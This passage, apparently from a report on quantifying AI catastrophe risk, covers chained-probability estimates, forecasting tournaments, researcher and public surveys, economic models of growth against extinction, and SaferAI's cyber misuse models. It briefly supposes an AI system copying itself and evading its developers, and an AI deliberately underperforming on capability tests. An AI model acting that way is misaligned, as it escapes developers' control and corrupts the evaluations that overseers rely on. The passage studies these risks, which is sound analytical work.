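| Adjust halfway | 34% | 46% | 56% | 61% | 5.3% |
| Adjust fully | 34% | 57% | 78% | 87% | 13.2% |

The true chance that all the steps happen is 13.2%, because each step that happens is further evidence that the problem is hard. Conditional probabilities fully account for this correlation, but only if the forecaster raises them from 34% for the first step to 87% for the last. A forecaster who makes only half of this adjustment will get less than half the true probability, even if they sincerely believe they have taken the earlier steps into account.

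Leaving out other routes to catastrophe makes the estimate too low. If the chain of premises gives 5% and there is an independent 3% chance of catastrophe by some other route, the total is about 7.9%. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound for this reason, but would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is some evidence that his answer didn't depend on the number of steps, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

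Multiplying a chain of probabilities can raise an estimate of catastrophe as well as lower it. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Whether the writer treats survival or catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold can therefore affect the estimate more than any single probability.

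The same dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. The blogger then gave a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. The blogger addressed the multiple-stage fallacy by arguing that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

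Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, replies that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than expected, so better methods should look less promising than before. Raising those methods' chance of failure from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. Harms also gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone assigns a 99% chance of surviving each of the next 100 years because 99% sounds cautious, and ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

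The best use of such a chain is probably to find out where people disagree. As an estimate of the total it needs a check against a direct answer, and a gap like the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% is a sign that they should revise something. (Part of that gap may be an artefact, because multiplying a group's median answers needn't give the median of its members' products.)

### The existential risk tournament

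The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to collect direct answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they forecast alone at first and later discussed their reasons in teams. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

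A prize for accuracy is no use as an incentive if the outcome won't be known until 2100. For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives them a reason to think carefully and to understand their opponents, but it also rewards them for agreeing with the consensus, whether or not it is right.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
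|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |

Individual answers varied much more than the medians. The middle 90% of answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

One critic noticed that four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background reading were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. The superforecasters had the same list but gave estimates far below 5%, so the list can't fully explain the experts' estimates. A participant also wrote that their own group had hardly argued. If that was common, the gap between the medians is weak evidence about whether better arguments could have closed it.

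### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
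| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four questions depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one question than to four independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the results about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence. Any one result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four, which is modest evidence that they understood AI progress better. This evidence bears directly on the early steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether powerful systems get built, but hardly at all on whether people would lose control of them.

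The two groups were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and people's estimates of long-term risk. Forecasting accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

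The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), all three groups predicted the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their medians were between 3 and 4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

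### Questions that might change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to work out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The definition included severe falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Neither group moved far towards the other.

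They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The answer to one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. So even if both groups update as they said they would, most of the disagreement will probably remain after 2030.

Lohn partly explains the disagreement between concerned and sceptical participants. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and benchmark results cannot settle how much to trust such arguments.

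The institute has developed a way to search for cruxes systematically, called a conditional tree. Experts propose near-term questions and estimate the probability of a catastrophe after each possible answer. The questions that would shift the estimate most go into the tree. Suppose you put the risk at 10% and can follow one of two questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average shift |
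|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI pass a certain exam? | 50% | 12% | 8% | 2 points |
| Will an AI system copy itself and evade its developers for a month? | 10% | 46% | 6% | 7.2 points |

In both rows, the two possible risks average 10% when weighted by their chances, as they must if your beliefs are consistent. The second question is more than three times as informative, although the answer will probably be "no". Unlike the value of information, the average shift doesn't depend on whether the answer would change what you do.

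### Surveys of researchers and the public

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but they usually don't reward accuracy or let participants hear other views. The standard reference is a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

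Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey. If those who didn't reply would all have said zero, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.4%. That assumption is extreme, but a substantial bias in either direction is possible. The question's wording also affected the answers. Another group, asked for the chance of the same outcome arising from human *inability to control* advanced AI, gave a higher median of 10%. The outcome should be no more likely to arise from this one cause than from AI advances of any kind, so the difference resembles the laboratory finding that naming a cause makes an outcome seem more probable.

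*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% among people surveyed at Harvard University before the event started. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. It is impossible to tell how much each of these differences affected the result.

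*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. Carlsmith similarly noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be concerned about it already, and that he found it hard to correct for their influence.

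Public statements by individual researchers are harder still to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a figure of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of such measures and that they would remove the risk, his overall estimate would be 35%.

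Polls of the public mostly use words instead of numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults surveyed by YouGov in October 2025 considered the destruction of humanity by AI "somewhat" or "very" likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another American poll, in which about two thirds saw a moderate risk. That poll appeared a week after Hubinger's statement made headlines, which may have affected the answers. People use "somewhat likely" for a wide range of probabilities, so neither result means that the typical American puts the risk above 50%.

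People can expect AI to do good overall and still worry about a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That view doesn't require a high estimate of the risk, since someone who put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% could hold it if they thought the delay would do little harm.

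These polls are good evidence that concern is common among people who work on AI, and repeating the same question can show whether it is growing. They are much weaker evidence about the risk itself. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, and in the tournament the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and the evidence held by researchers who have read the same papers is not fully independent.

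### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no comparable record and no established theory, so forecasters can only express their intuitions as numbers. A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because most of those questions are about more common events. A forecaster who can reliably tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance may be unable to tell one in a hundred from one in a million, and finding out would take a huge number of resolved forecasts.

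The tournament results support much of this. Accuracy on short-term questions didn't correlate with views on long-term risk, and informed people gave answers that differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. The inference that unreliable estimates are unusable is weaker. Carlsmith replies to this kind of scepticism that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. A government that permits a technology without conditions acts as if the risk were below some level. Similarly, the firm in the release example can justify releasing its system untested only if it puts the chance of harm below about 0.55%. Declining to state a number leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder to challenge.

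A survey median can mislead governments that use it to set policy, because an overall probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20% without new safety rules and 2% with them, and is 90% sure that the rules will pass. Their overall estimate is 3.8%. If officials see this low number and drop the rules as unnecessary, the forecaster's estimate rises to 20%. Harms objects for a similar reason to low estimates that rely on the possibility that humanity might decide to stop. To compare policies, officials need a separate probability for each one, and hardly any of the surveys collect these.

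Officials can also check whether the disagreement affects a particular decision. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The measure would save an expected 160 million lives by the concerned group's estimate of 20%, and 960,000 by the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Both groups should support the measure if saving 960,000 lives would justify its cost, and both should reject it if even saving 160 million would not. The choice depends on who is right only if the cost falls between those limits.

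Narayanan and Kapoor would object that 0.12% is no more trustworthy than 20%, and that the true figure might be thousands of times lower. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This advice is sound for measures with other benefits, but it doesn't help officials decide on a measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, such as a pause in training the most powerful models. For that decision, they have to rely on someone's estimate of the risk.

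## Economic models that weigh the benefits of AI against extinction

The simplest way to use a probability of extinction is to multiply it by the number of people alive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does this for a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million).

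This calculation treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it instead meant a thousandth of a 5% risk, the reduction would save only about 410,000 lives in expectation. The calculation also counts every death equally, regardless of age, and ignores people not yet born. The 0.1% is an assumption, and Gowers says he is far too uncertain about the risk to argue for any particular view of it.

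The calculation also leaves out what people would give up by taking a precaution. This hardly matters when the precaution takes only a few mathematicians' time, but halting AI might mean giving up higher incomes and new medicines. Economists have built models to weigh those benefits against the risk of extinction.

### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people use it for *T* years and survive, they keep their higher consumption forever and face no further risk. Death has a utility of 0. With growth *g*, yearly risk δ and starting consumption *c₀*, expected utility is proportional to

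e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c₀*e^(*gT*))

Another year of use puts everything at risk with probability δ, an expected loss of δ*u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. People should stop when the two are equal:

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so the AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop using the AI when that value reaches 10.

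With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the ratio of consumption to today's level. It reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after consumption grows by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 96%.

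Running a one-in-three risk of extinction gains surprisingly little. With logarithmic utility, expected utility is 6 without AI and 6.7 after 40 years of using it (a 0.67 chance of survival times a utility of 10). Stopping after 20 years would give 6.55, which keeps almost four fifths of the gain and reduces the risk from 33% to 18%. Someone who doubts the model would therefore lose little by stopping much earlier.

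If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the equation is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start, whichever of these utility functions they have. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones describes both of his risk figures as "completely made up".

Whether utility has an upper limit matters just as much. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7, a sixth more than today's 6, however rich people become. Logarithmic utility has no limit. Jones shows the effect in a second model, where AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start and consumption would grow by 2% a year without it. These are the largest risks worth taking:

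| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, so the future is worth a third more, and a 25% chance of losing it would cancel that gain. Most of the 29% in the middle row therefore comes from longer lives. If medicine would make the same progress without such a dangerous AI, the acceptable risk falls towards 4.9%.

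### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. But people should spend that much only if the money would remove the risk.

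In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, with diminishing returns after that. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

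Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation with ten million combinations of values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100%. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99% of that removable part. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger ranged from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Raising the upper limit for the risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

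The 8.1% is an average of the best spending levels across many runs, in each of which the planner knows all the inputs exactly. A planner who is unsure of the inputs might do best to spend a different amount. The average also depends on the input ranges, which Jones chose without any data on how much safety spending achieves. In the main case, the best spending would be zero if a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, rather than half.

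The model's optimal spending on reducing the risk would be zero if the chance of extinction were below about 0.24%. If the estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration referred to extinction within ten years, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would imply spending nothing, and the concerned group's estimate of 20% would imply spending about 46% of GDP a year. Models like this show how much spending each estimate implies, but they provide no evidence about which estimate is right.

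Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach more cautious conclusions. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a future in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. In that future, consumption grows by as much as 30% a year if the AI's goals match human welfare, and everyone dies at once if they don't. With a discount rate of 3% and their preferred relative risk aversion of 1.5, the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 0.28%, compared with 45% under logarithmic utility.

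The 0.28% is so low partly because of how they set the value of life. Their results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would be worth nothing, which looks like today's consumption in dollars. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million. Jones adjusts the utility function so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption. Making the same adjustment here, with everything else unchanged, gives much higher limits:

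| Relative risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion makes people much more cautious, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends on a value of life far above the values governments use.

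Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to eliminate the risk. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Removing even a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, is worth about 25%.

These sacrifices are smaller than they sound, because people would make them in an economy growing by 30% a year. Someone who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would return to today's level of consumption after about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But people's willingness to pay to remove a risk doesn't show that more spending would remove it, and Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, don't model what the money would achieve.

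### The value of waiting

People can also delay AI instead of choosing once between using it and giving it up. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied delay for transformative technologies in general. According to Jones, they found that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are irreversible.

Suppose, for example, that a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being harmful and causing a loss of 60 a year. After one year, everyone will know which it is, even if no one has adopted it. If withdrawing the technology would end the harm, adopting it now has an expected value of 84, and waiting a year has an expected value of 81. If the harm would continue for all ten years even after withdrawal, adopting now is worth only 30, while waiting is still worth 81. Waiting has no advantage if people learn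 nothing during the year.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of extinction from launching a very powerful AI against other dangers that could destroy humanity first. In the model, it is worth waiting as long as safety research improves humanity's chances by more than the other dangers reduce them. If launching today would carry a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best time to launch is in about 16 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

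The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks the same question from the point of view of people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century even if humanity survives. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

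When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly it falls. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people alive today die each year that they wait. This table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year, no discounting | Risk falls 10% a year, 3% discount rate | Risk falls 1% a year, 3% discount rate |
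|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 76 years |

With a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Binder's approach gives a 16-year wait and Bostrom's gives none. The results differ because Binder counts only the end of humanity as a harm of waiting, while Bostrom counts every individual death.

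Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a very powerful system exists and researchers can test it. In versions of the model that include this assumption, the best strategy is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He adds that the models alone do not justify any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could, for example, drive the work underground or last forever. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

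Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's first model, then reported a year later that a programming error had affected the results. With the corrected code, pausing was sometimes best.

### Future generations and discounting

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to people who don't yet exist, except where living people care about them. If their lives count too, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay to new technology could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

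In Jones's spending model, giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises optimal spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In Gowers's calculation, reducing extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 108 million lives if 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes and said the view he had analysed was only one part of a plausible moral outlook. Others disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One cited falling birth rates as a sign that they don't care much, while another cited plans to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years as a sign that they do.

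Discounting can make people more or less willing to take the risk. In Bostrom's model, the benefit of AI is mostly extra centuries of life. A 3% discount rate makes distant years worth very little, so the largest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a higher discount rate lowers the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, because the benefits of rapid growth build up over time. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, the limit is 69% at a discount rate of 1% and 34% at a rate of 5%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, a higher rate would instead make people more willing to build it. Someone with a 5% rate would accept AI if extinction were at least 30 years away, while someone with a 1% rate would require at least 85 years. Without discounting, a future that never ends has infinite value, so no finite future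 can match it.

Giving more weight to the future favours caution only if AI's main effect on the future is the risk of extinction. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2, reducing the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on death rates. (The rate can be negative because it allows for births.) If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would also live longer.

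### Who may accept the risk for everyone

People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to use AI. In Jones's first model, with a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average amount values a year of life at 2.5 years of their consumption. They would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%. At Jones's 1% risk, the poorer person would therefore want to use the AI, and the richer person would want to stop it at once.

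Age matters in a similar way. Under Bostrom's assumptions and a 3% discount rate, a person with five years left to live would accept a launch with up to an 87% chance of killing them, while a person with 75 years left would accept up to 29%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would support an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But a model that adds up everyone's expected years of life can support a launch that most young people would refuse.

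Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Kulveit replied that a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas the model's planner decides for everyone based only on the length and quality of their lives. This is close to Howard's objection to imposing large risks on people without their agreement. The models cannot represent a refusal, so they can't be used to answer that objection.

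Growiec and Prettner expect that, in practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision. They think these people are unusually willing to take existential risks and may also feel forced to by competition. The acceptable risk in their model depends heavily on risk aversion, so who decides could matter more than any plausible change in the growth rate. Binder adds that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. If safety research made AI less dangerous, they might launch it sooner, so spreading safety techniques would not always reduce the total risk.

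Even a planner who represented everyone would have to decide whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

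## Scenario models that estimate the harm from AI misuse

The economic models take the probability of a catastrophe as given. Researchers who study AI misuse have instead tried to build their estimates from parts, as reactor engineers do. They have mostly started with harms that are smaller than extinction and far more common. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management. In December 2025 it published a general method and nine models of cyberattacks.

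### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into six steps. Analysts start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime, SaferAI kept nine of the 560 possible combinations because they seemed realistic and likely to change with AI. Analysts then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of several steps in the attack, as they would along a path through an event tree.

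The third step is to estimate a baseline value for every factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. SaferAI took these figures from incident reports and case studies and had experts check them. To test how carefully one expert was checking, it falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This small test suggests that he wasn't just approving whatever he received.

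Next, analysts pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that bear on each factor. SaferAI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate what each factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI could reliably do. Some of the tasks are too hard for any existing system, so analysts can also use the answers to estimate the harm from future systems. Finally, they combine all the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

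Here is the basic calculation with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 24 | 1.2 times | 14% |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times | 37% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25 times | 17% |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $180 million | 3.6 times | 100% |

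No single factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than triples because the increases multiply. Each factor's share of the total increase is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. SaferAI uses the same method to find where the added risk comes from, which is useful for deciding what to defend first.

### From one number to a range

Suppose you are 90% sure that each of the four figures in the "With AI" column is right to within a factor of two, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A simulation draws a value for each factor, multiplies the four together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results depend heavily on whether the errors are independent:

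| | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Median yearly damage | $180 million | $180 million |
| Middle 90% of results | $45–720 million | $11 million–$2.9 billion |
| Mean yearly damage | $257 million | $745 million |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 2% | 15% |

In the right-hand column, a single unknown, such as how useful AI is to criminals, moves all four factors up or down together. This shared cause makes the mean almost three times as high, even though the best guess for each factor is the same in both columns. Someone who only multiplied the four best guesses would miss the difference.

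SaferAI's simulation partly accounts for dependence between the factors. Each run takes all the factors from one expert, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together. Otherwise it mostly treats the factors as independent, although a more profitable attack would presumably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues also describe a source of error that would affect every model at once, and they expect it to matter more than any other input. If tests understate what an AI system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately underperforms, all the estimates will be too low.

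The simulated range describes uncertainty about *average* yearly damage. Damage in a particular year could fall well outside it, especially if a few rare attacks cause most of the losses. The method probably underestimates the total in that case, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extreme losses separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. They defined "current" AI by the best scores available in late 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and compared it with the baseline and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task.

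One of the nine scenarios is ransomware aimed at small companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. In the baseline, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to roughly $102 million a year. To check whether the ransoms in this scenario were plausible, SaferAI scaled them up to all similar criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with a reported worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. This is some evidence that the baseline is about the right size, though the scaling assumes that all these criminals earn roughly the same.

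Current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud. AI that could solve every task generally raised it further. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. There was no clear sign that AI helped unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates were lower with current AI because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. One explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers who were already competent. But the drop may also be a product of the estimation method, because some of the estimates with AI had much narrower ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline loss is $1 million nine times in ten and $31 million otherwise,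 the mean is $4 million. An estimator who predicts that the loss with AI will always be $2 million has doubled the typical loss but halved the mean.

In one set of simulations of ransomware attacks on small companies, the most likely yearly damage was $103 million with current AI, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every task, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The difference between the two levels of AI is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about either. The $103 million can't be compared with the baseline of $102 million, because it is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher, while the baseline is a simple product of best guesses.

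Murray and colleagues say nobody should use the exact figures to make decisions yet. They think the results are more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to improve first.

### Human and simulated experts

Those ransomware ranges came from language models simulating experts. SaferAI had invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to join a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Nine agreed, and each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, all with ranges and explanations. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small companies.

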